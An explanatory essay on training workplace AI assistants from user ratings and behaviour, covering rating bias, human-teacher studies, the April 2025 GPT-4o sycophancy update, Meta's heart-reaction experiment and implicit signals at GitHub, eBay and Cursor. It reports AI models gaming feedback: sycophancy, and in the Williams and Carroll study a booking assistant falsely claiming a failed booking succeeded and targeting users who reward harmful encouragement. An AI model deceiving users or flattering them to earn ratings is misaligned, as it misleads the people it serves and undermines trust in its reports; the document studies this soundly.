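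The method fails when the chance of rating depends on the opinion. In the first example, the company can see that users rate 3.6% of answers overall. Weighting every rating by $1/0.036$ multiplies the thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally, so the positive share stays at 44%. The right weights are 50 for a thumbs-up and 10 for a thumbs-down, but calculating them requires the number of satisfied people who stayed silent, which is what the company is trying to find out. More detail about departments, devices and times of day helps only as far as it predicts the hidden opinion.

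Even when the visible facts are good enough, weighting can't correct for Adobe's two silent clients, because their estimated rating probability is zero and there are no ratings to weight. Very low probabilities also make the result unstable. At a rate of 0.16%, roughly how often dislikes appeared in Hong and colleagues' sessions, each rating, including any misclick, would count for 625 answers. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, which brings back some of the bias.

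The solution is to get opinions from people who wouldn't normally give them. The company could pick answers at random, directly ask the users who received them, and work hard to get replies. If 80% are satisfied while 44% of the ordinary ratings are positive, then $k$ is about 5, and the company can use that value to correct later ratings until users' habits or the buttons change. Adobe instead had annotators label production conversations, with sensitive details masked, so its error figures did not depend on users' clicks. This labelling measures whether answers were right, which matters more for the hotel cap than whether employees liked them.

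### Rewards from people who are trying to teach

All of this assumes that a click accurately reflects whether the user was satisfied. But people often mean something else by a reward, even when their only task is to train a machine.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot chose its own actions, such as picking up the flour or using the spoon on the bowl. The teacher could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could attach it to a particular object. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats each reward as feedback on what has just happened.

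Many teachers used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with it yet, so the reward made sense only as a hint to pick it up. On average, 69.8% of the teachers' rewards were positive, and most teachers gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suggest that people may have stopped giving negative rewards because the robot didn't visibly react to them.

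The teachers gave more rewards once they saw that the robot was learning, and many stopped attaching rewards to objects because it made no difference. Employees who see nothing change after a thumbs-down may likewise stop clicking, and the number of ratings would then fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

One response is to change the learner to suit the teachers. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action, and a second group of people taught it significantly better on several measures. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) also report that a learner can benefit from treating praise and criticism differently instead of as equal and opposite signals. A separate encouragement button makes people less likely to use the evaluation button for encouragement.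 An organisation could easily copy this by giving employees a way to say thanks that never enters the training data.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly what people think a reward does. Participants taught virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without stepping in the garden. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

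If a reward is a message, it makes sense to reward every correct step. But a dog that only wants as many rewards as possible will exploit this by walking up the path, returning through the garden and starting again, earning more on each lap without ever entering the house. Of 39 participants, 36 gave rewards that allowed at least one such loop with a net positive reward. One six-step loop earned an average of +1.20. In a later experiment, participants kept rewarding the steps along the path even after the dog had done the task perfectly for days, although the rewards gradually shrank.

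Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train algorithms. Some maximised reward, while others treated each reward as a clue to what the teacher wanted. People taught the second kind successfully, but the reward-maximising learners mostly kept collecting rewards on the path without finishing. The teachers didn't cut back their rewards to stop this. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), people can teach simple concepts to other people almost as well as is theoretically possible, so the problem seems to be a mismatch with the learner rather than a general inability to teach.

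This matters mainly for assistants that work in several steps. Ho and colleagues point out that when a learner makes only one choice, rewarding it as a message looks the same as rewarding it as an incentive. A single answer about the hotel cap is one such case. But suppose the assistant files the whole claim, and the employee gives a thumbs-up at each of four helpful steps. If training adds up the ratings, an assistant could earn six instead of four by inserting two needless confirmation questions, even though the employee only meant "yes, carry on".

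People given the same task of teaching a dog used rewards differently. Of the 39 participants, 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being anywhere on the path, even if it was walking the wrong way, so their praise meant that its position was allowed, not that its last step was right. The other eight followed various other patterns.

These differences also affect what silence means. Ho and colleagues cite a finding by Loftin and colleagues that people use different strategies when they train a machine with rewards and punishments. Suppose a learner makes the right move half the time. If its trainer praises nine in ten right moves and never criticises, a move met with silence has only a 9% chance of being right. If the trainer instead criticises nine in ten wrong moves and never praises, that chance is 91%. A learner that doesn't know which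 trainer it has can't interpret silence.

At work, a missing rating is even less informative. In the earlier example, where satisfied users rate 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, an unrated answer has an 81% chance of having satisfied the user, compared with 80% for answers overall. Treating unrated answers as good or bad therefore adds many labels but almost no information.

### The cost of assuming that someone is teaching

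A company has to decide whether to treat a user's click as an attempt to teach the assistant or as just a reaction. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this choice for robots that learn a goal by watching people. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will show the robot what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

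In their example, a robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees someone take the pavement. The literal robot assumes that the person would use the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed. Starting from even odds, it still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. The pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching it. A teacher who wanted to show that grass was allowed would have walked on it, so this robot concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking home, the pedagogic robot has become certain of something it had little reason to believe.

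Milli and Dragan prove that this error is never less costly than the opposite one. Write $V_{PL}$ for the payoff that a pedagogic person and a literal robot share, with the person's letter first, and label the other three pairs in the same way. Then

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a robot that takes a teacher literally misses some of what the person is teaching, but the pair still does at least as well as if the person hadn't tried to teach. Treating a non-teacher as a teacher gives the worst result of the four.

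They also checked this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. In one condition, participants played an ordinary game. In the other, they knew that a learner would watch and that they would also earn the points the learner scored. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that people told to teach don't always do so, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of them. Giving the robot a more accurate model of human behaviour didn't solve the problem.

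These were demonstrations rather than ratings, and the proof assumes that the person and the machine want the same thing. An employee who hopes to claim £180 doesn't share the company's goal, which is, if anything, more reason for caution. The same mistake is easy to make with a thumbs-down. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's answers about expenses is wrong. If a careful teacher marked down 10% of the wrong answers and only 0.1% of the correct ones, a thumbs-down from them would mean a 92% chance of an error. Ordinary employees might also mark down 10% of the wrong answers, but click thumbs-down on 5% of the correct ones because they dislike the result. Their thumbs-down would mean only an 18% chance of an error, which is a good reason to check the answer but a poor one to train the assistant against it.

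A thumbs-down log doesn't record what the rating was for, and people who give a thumbs-down may not notice this gap because they expect the other side to understand the reason. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message but causes the recipient no loss to be as effective as one that does cause a loss. In experiments by Mott and Solomon (2025), people's predictions of how someone would behave after a punishment depended on what that person believed it was for, even when the belief was wrong.

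### What people mean by a click at work

People sometimes give feedback to vent. One participant in Frik and colleagues' tests wanted to be able to take back feedback sent "in the heat of the moment", and the prototype offered an "Unsend" link for six seconds after each submission. Many participants didn't notice the link until the researchers pointed it out, and an employee in a hurry would probably miss it too.

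People may give a thumbs-up to say thank you, as some customers in Hong and Potteiger's paper did when they gave high ratings for a proper handover. They may also approve of an answer because it matches their views, or because the assistant went along with a request it should have refused.

Other users give feedback in the hope of getting help or a better answer. Several of Frik and colleagues' participants wanted a link to customer service or troubleshooting help in the feedback process, and a few assumed that the option to attach their user ID was for requesting a follow-up. ChatGPT users see the request to compare a regenerated answer with the first only after they have asked for another try. Someone who clicks thumbs-down hoping for a better answer may be objecting to one missing detail, or may just want to see an alternative.

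An employee may also click thumbs-down simply because they dislike the £150 cap. The easiest way to send that feedback to finance, and keep it out of the training data, is to offer a reason such as "The answer is clear, but I disagree with the policy" after the click. Participants in the eBay tests liked ready-made reasons, partly because they thought these would help the feedback reach the right people, and most considered a list of eight a reasonable length.

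None of these studies counted how often each motive leads people to click a rating for a workplace assistant. A company could find out by asking a random sample of people, soon after they click, what they wanted to happen, rather than guessing from the log.

### When helping the assistant may cost you your job

Employees have a motive to withhold good feedback that users of a consumer chatbot mostly don't, because the company may need fewer employees if the assistant learns to do their work. Better feedback transfers more of an employee's knowledge to the assistant. Outside companies pay people for this kind of teaching, typically $20 to $200 an hour according to the CBS programme 60 Minutes, while employees who use a feedback button get no extra pay for it.

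A dispute at Meta shows how staff can react. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) traces it through the original news reports. The Verge reported on 22 April 2026 that Meta had told its American staff it would record how they used their work computers, including mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers. In a memo, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents mainly do the work and people "direct, review and help them improve". When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth said this was not possible on a work laptop.

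The next day, the BBC reported that Meta planned to cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people. The cuts came on 20 May, according to WIRED. By 3 June more than 1,500 people had signed a staff petition, the BBC reported. WIRED then reported that more people inside Meta than intended had been able to access some of the recorded data, and that the company paused the programme on 22 June. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. Business Insider reported on 11 September that the programme was still suspended, that Meta said any return would be optional, and that the petition had passed 1,800 signatures.

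The petition is good evidence that many staff objected, but they may have objected to surveillance as much as to training a replacement. Meta also did not ask them to rate anything. It is not yet known whether employees elsewhere hold back ratings or corrections for fear of losing their jobs. This would be hard to tell from a feedback log, because neither a worried expert who stays silent nor someone who never noticed the button leaves any feedback.

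If people do hold back, the company probably loses its most valuable feedback. A new employee who marks down a confusing answer gives away very little, but a finance officer who teaches the assistant every exception to the hotel cap gives away much of what makes them hard to replace. Weighting ratings by department or seniority would not recover that knowledge, because it was never put in the log. A company that wants it will probably have to make teaching the assistant part of the job, with paid time for it and a credible promise about how the company will use the results.

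## What happens when a model is trained to earn good ratings

Even if a company's ratings fairly represented what all its employees thought, training on them could make its assistant worse. Training strengthens whatever earned good ratings, which can include flattery, reassurance and saying yes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. A common form is sycophancy, telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

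### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal can be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

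Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much of the damage that signal caused.

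Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had trained on thumbs ratings. Either better answers or more flattering ones could have improved the result.

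Some of the expert testers, who spend time with each new model before release, said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it either. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against concerns that nobody could quantify, and it released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

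The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. A company with a much smaller assistant could adopt the same rule. If a finance officer reads fifty answers about expenses and thinks the new version has become evasive about the hotel cap, that is reason enough to delay the release and investigate.

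### How a mild preference for agreement grows

The newest evidence suggests that people have only a mild preference for answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had picked the better of several answers. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user and judged whether agreement was appropriate. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 92% of the time.

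In Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of different models, users preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from people in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

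Some of this preference for agreement is reasonable, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. When they made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Whether raters reward unwarranted agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, yet a model trained on their ratings can still learn that agreeing earns better ratings.

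A mild preference can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the same objective as OpenAI's summary training, with reward $r$, drift penalty $\beta$ and original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that does best on this objective has

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

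Suppose an employee writes, "I can claim the full £180, can't I?" Let $p$ be the share of the original model's answers that go along with this mistake. To keep things simple, suppose that every answer that agrees scores higher than every answer that corrects the employee, by the same amount $\Delta$. The share after training, $p^*$, then satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

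In the Chatbot Arena comparisons where one answer was more agreeable, people preferred it 59% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 0.36. With $\beta = 0.2$, training would multiply the odds of agreement by about six. If the original model agreed with the employee's mistake 10% of the time, the trained one would do so about 40% of the time. The 40% is only an illustration, because the 59% includes cases where the user was right and real training usually rewards accuracy as well.

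The result depends heavily on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it did so once in 1,000 answers, the same training would raise that to only about six in 1,000. A model that already states the cap confidently would therefore become only slightly more sycophantic about it.

Shapira and colleagues also show that light training can be a poor guide to heavier training, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose a model agrees with users 10% of the time before training. Every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 4. Agreeing answers average only 0.4, so the reward appears to favour correction. Light training, with a strong penalty ($\beta = 10$), lowers the rate of agreement to 9.5%, but heavier training, with a weaker penalty ($\beta = 1$), raises it to 21%. A company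 that saw less flattery after a cautious trial therefore couldn't assume that more training on the same ratings would be safe.

In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement with false beliefs were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every set-up the researchers tried. They propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. This requires a way to recognise that the belief is false. The travel policy could show whether a belief about the hotel cap is false, but no document would settle whether a client dinner was "reasonable".

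Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from AI judges. When the judges' instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

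### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. Han and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner test by training three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted heart reactions.

Users of Meta's assistant can press on a message and add a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal over thumbs partly because it had the strongest positive link with users coming back. When the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often.

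Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in the million examples it used to train a predictor. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer and a label for whether the answer got a heart. In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the predictor ranked answers that got a heart above answers that didn't 85% of the time.

The predictor forecast users' reactions to new models very well. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts, and averaged the predictor's scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate at which users gave hearts when Meta tested each version on live users. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.8.

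Ratings are valuable for forecasting whether people will like a new version less. A company can make this forecast before anyone uses the new version, and without training the assistant on the ratings. Han and colleagues recommend combining the forecast with checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, because the predictor mainly picks up a positive tone. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

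All three versions were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in live heart reactions | (baseline) | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
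| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Live messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training led real users to give more hearts, as Meta wanted, but the absolute increase was small. A 28% rise on a base of 0.1% means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller rise runs from under 1% to about 19%.

Most of the visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

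The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart at the end of a friendly chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes answered a series of unclear messages with a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a question. Losing "How can I help you further?" does little harm, but an expenses assistant that stopped asking which city the hotel was in would have to guess.

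The loss of helpfulness has a less obvious explanation. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so the two rewards didn't simply conflict. But adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts to weights that had summed to 1 cut the helpfulness reward's share of the total from 70% to 54%. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that effort spent on raising hearts leaves less for the other goals. This resembles OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, in which the new signals mattered partly because they weakened an old one.

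Safety did conflict with hearts, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal and the predictor sometimes marked down correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the predictor's training data, with little success. They consider a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, and the repetitive goodbyes didn't appear at that level, but safety violations rose as much at 0.1 as at 0.3. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, but have not yet tested this.

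### Whether good ratings go with real benefit

Meta's test shows that training can produce answers people like more. Finding out whether those answers help people more is harder, because users may not know whether an answer helped them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is a study led by Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. The researchers used AI classifiers to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, make their value judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. They call this disempowerment potential. They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average.

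The pattern was different where the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted against their own values, or taken on judgements that weren't really theirs, gave far fewer. Sharma and colleagues point out that signs of the latter two harms often include expressions of regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only once the user has noticed it.

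These comparisons can't show that people prefer harmful answers to careful ones. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks to be told what to do may just be pleased to get an answer. Severe cases are also rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones.

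The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers didn't much change the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore less tilted towards disempowering answers than the raw thumbs ratings were, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

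A trial by Microsoft Research in October 2026 is closer to office work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers each wrote two briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company. For the first brief, 144 people used an ordinary chat window beside their document. The other 153 used a version with a scaffold, a set of on-screen controls that prompted them to state their message, reader and purpose and then choose an approach and a structure.

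An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, after the researchers had removed headings and other formatting. The scaffold raised the average score by 0.089 points, or 0.29 standard deviations. But people who used the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.77. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the drop was 0.342 points, which is a little under half a standard deviation by a rough calculation from its confidence interval.

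The AI judge agreed moderately with human raters, whose own scores also support the quality result. They scored 107 of the briefs and rated those written with the scaffold 0.44 points higher than those written without it, a larger advantage than the AI judge found. However, the human raters saw the briefs with formatting, which may have helped the scaffold group.

A company choosing between the two versions by rated helpfulness would have dropped the one that produced better work. But people with the scaffold spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and reported a higher mental load. Many of them might reasonably have preferred to save twelve minutes rather than produce a slightly better brief. A helpfulness rating reflects both the quality of the work and the effort it took, and an employer may weigh the two differently from the raters.

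Some of the benefit also appeared after people had given their rating. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold, and both groups took about 11 minutes. Those who had used the scaffold earlier wrote better briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, and gave the AI clearer instructions. Kewenig and colleagues recruited participants online rather than studying people in their own jobs, and asked about helpfulness in a survey. A thumbs-up button at work might give a different result, but it could not capture a benefit that appears in the next task.

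### Failures that users can't see

Before the GPT-4o update, an experiment with simulated users had produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a small Llama 3 model in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

The case most like workplace use was an assistant that booked tickets. Its booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give negative feedback if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant falsely claimed the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea.

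The researchers then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In another setting, users described personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and give them that encouragement, while treating the rest appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change.

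Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. The models were also small, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Later work with real people supports part of the warning. The GPT-4o update showed that real ratings could contribute to sycophancy in a major product, and Sharma and colleagues found that users do approve of some conversations that may harm them. But Meta's model, which was also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, learned to be too cheerful and say goodbye too often rather than to lie. None of this later work reports a model that singled out a small group of real users for harmful treatment.

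The booking case remains relevant because any user, gullible or not, may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that says a booking succeeded if they can't see that it failed. The same could happen with an assistant that files expense claims if the employee rates it before the claim reaches finance. Waiting for the finance system to confirm the claim would prevent that mistake, however pleased the employee was. A separate risk is that people who use their ratings to steer an assistant can change the model for everyone who shares it.

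### From consumer chat to workplace tasks

Most of this evidence comes from people chatting with general-purpose assistants, and some of it probably applies only weakly at work. Meta's largest gains were in role-play and companionship, and Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. An assistant that answers questions about travel policy has few such conversations and can often look up a definite answer. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a model that starts out almost never agreeing with false claims will still rarely do so unless the reward for agreeing is large.

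This protection is weakest where the rules leave room for judgement. If the policy allows "reasonable" client entertainment, an assistant might approve a £400 dinner in half of its answers and question it in the rest. Employees would presumably rate approval higher. With the same reward gap and penalty as in the hotel calculation, training would raise the share of approvals from 50% to about 86%. The answers would contain no false statements, but the company's spending rules would have become looser without anyone in finance deciding that they should.

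The bias against refusals could be a bigger problem at work than in consumer chat. A consumer assistant mostly refuses dangerous or offensive requests, while a workplace assistant has to refuse ordinary ones, such as a £180 hotel claim, an early look at a colleague's salary band or a refund after the deadline. If employees react to these refusals as Meta's users did to refusals in chat, a reward based on their ratings would discourage many of the answers that the company most needs the assistant to get right.

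Workplace assistants may also have more information about the user, such as their job and past requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, with no further training. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and the researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so the effect may be smaller for routine requests. Still, a company that finds its assistant too agreeable should check what it puts in the prompt before concluding that the ratings are the cause.

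A smaller organisation would also find it harder to measure the effect of the training. Salesforce's assistant has about 300,000 conversations a year. If a company split that many evenly between two versions, and each conversation with the old version had a 0.1% chance of receiving a heart, the old version would get about 150 hearts. A 9.7% improvement would add about 15, less than the difference that chance alone would typically produce. At Adobe's rate of about one rating in four interactions, the same improvement would be easy to detect. To find a loss of accuracy, the company would still need people who know the policy to check a sample of answers from both versions.

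## What users do with the answer

Most answers never get a rating, but users do something with nearly all of them. An employee who asks about a £180 hotel bill may copy the answer into a claim, ask again in other words, close the window or phone finance. A company can use any of these actions as a behavioural signal, a form of implicit feedback. Users don't have to click a rating button, but the company has to record what they do at work, which Meta's staff objected to.

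Each action has an obvious meaning and at least one innocent cause that would look the same in the log.

| What the user does | What the log shows | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | The user took the text at that moment | They wanted it in the document to read properly later |
| Keeps it | The text is still there at a later check | Nobody has looked at it since |
| Deletes it | The text has gone | The trip fell through, so the whole claim went |
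| Asks again | A second request on the same subject | A good answer raised a further question |
| Gives up | The conversation stops without a result | They got what they needed and left |
| Escalates to a person | A colleague took over | The policy requires a person's approval |

Researchers have seen some of these mix-ups among programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers who were putting off thinking about a suggestion accepted it 98% of the time, compared with 12% when they were thinking about what new code to write. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) describes beginners who typed out a suggestion, often letter by letter, instead of pressing Tab to accept it. That would look like a rejection in a log. Others accepted code and deleted it straight away. Checking again an hour later would catch the deleted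 code, but not the retyped suggestions.

A company can learn something about how users feel from whether they accept suggestions. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) asked Copilot users how productive they felt and compared the replies with usage data. The share of suggestions people accepted matched their replies better than did measures of how much of the code stayed in place.

GitHub at first tuned Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing on that rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and it reports 20% more of them with its newer model.

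### Star ratings and search clicks at eBay

An early study at the shopping site eBay, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), compared explicit ratings with behaviour. The aim was to improve a model that translated product titles from English into Spanish.

Users gave about 148,000 ratings of one to five stars, covering 69,412 titles. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users'. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so the titles were hard to rate even for people who knew both languages. Users may have been rating the picture, the product or their purchase rather than the title. Training directly on the stars worked no better than training on random scores.

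The behavioural signal came from eBay's search. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the user clicked on a title, the team assumed that the product suited the search and rewarded the model for translating the title with the user's own words. For example, one person searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for a lock, so the reward would favour "candado" in that title.

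With this reward, the model's translations contained 68% of the words in users' queries, compared with 46% for the original model and 63% for a model trained on the same logged translations without the reward. On BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, the original model scored 28.4, the model trained without the reward 34.4 and the model trained with it 34.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on eBay's kind of text, and the behavioural signal mainly helped with search terms.

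The signal worked because Kreutzer and colleagues knew what each user was looking for and could compare the title with the query word by word. A click alone would have been much less informative. They also had to combine the reward with ordinary translation training, since the model would otherwise have learned to output only the query words.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Users' behaviour can also teach an assistant when to make no suggestion. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

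In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when $p$ is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and $-0.15$ for one with a 10% chance. More generally, if acceptance gives a reward of $a$ and rejection gives $-b$, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Cursor can set any threshold by changing these two values. Its real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

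The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion can save. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives it from the programmer's time. Let $V$ be the time needed to check a suggestion, $\tau$ the wait for it to appear, $W$ the time to write the code by hand and $E$ the time to edit a suggestion after accepting it. Without a suggestion, the programmer spends $W$. With one, they spend $V + \tau + pE + (1-p)W$ on average, which is less only if

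$$p > \frac{V + \tau}{W - E}$$

If checking takes 3 seconds, writing takes 20, editing takes 8 and there is no wait, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. If checking takes 9 seconds, it rises to 75%. An assistant that drafts replies about tax should therefore offer fewer drafts than one that completes lines of code, unless its drafts are much more likely to be right or save much more time.

Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes which suggestions the model makes. The company therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours.

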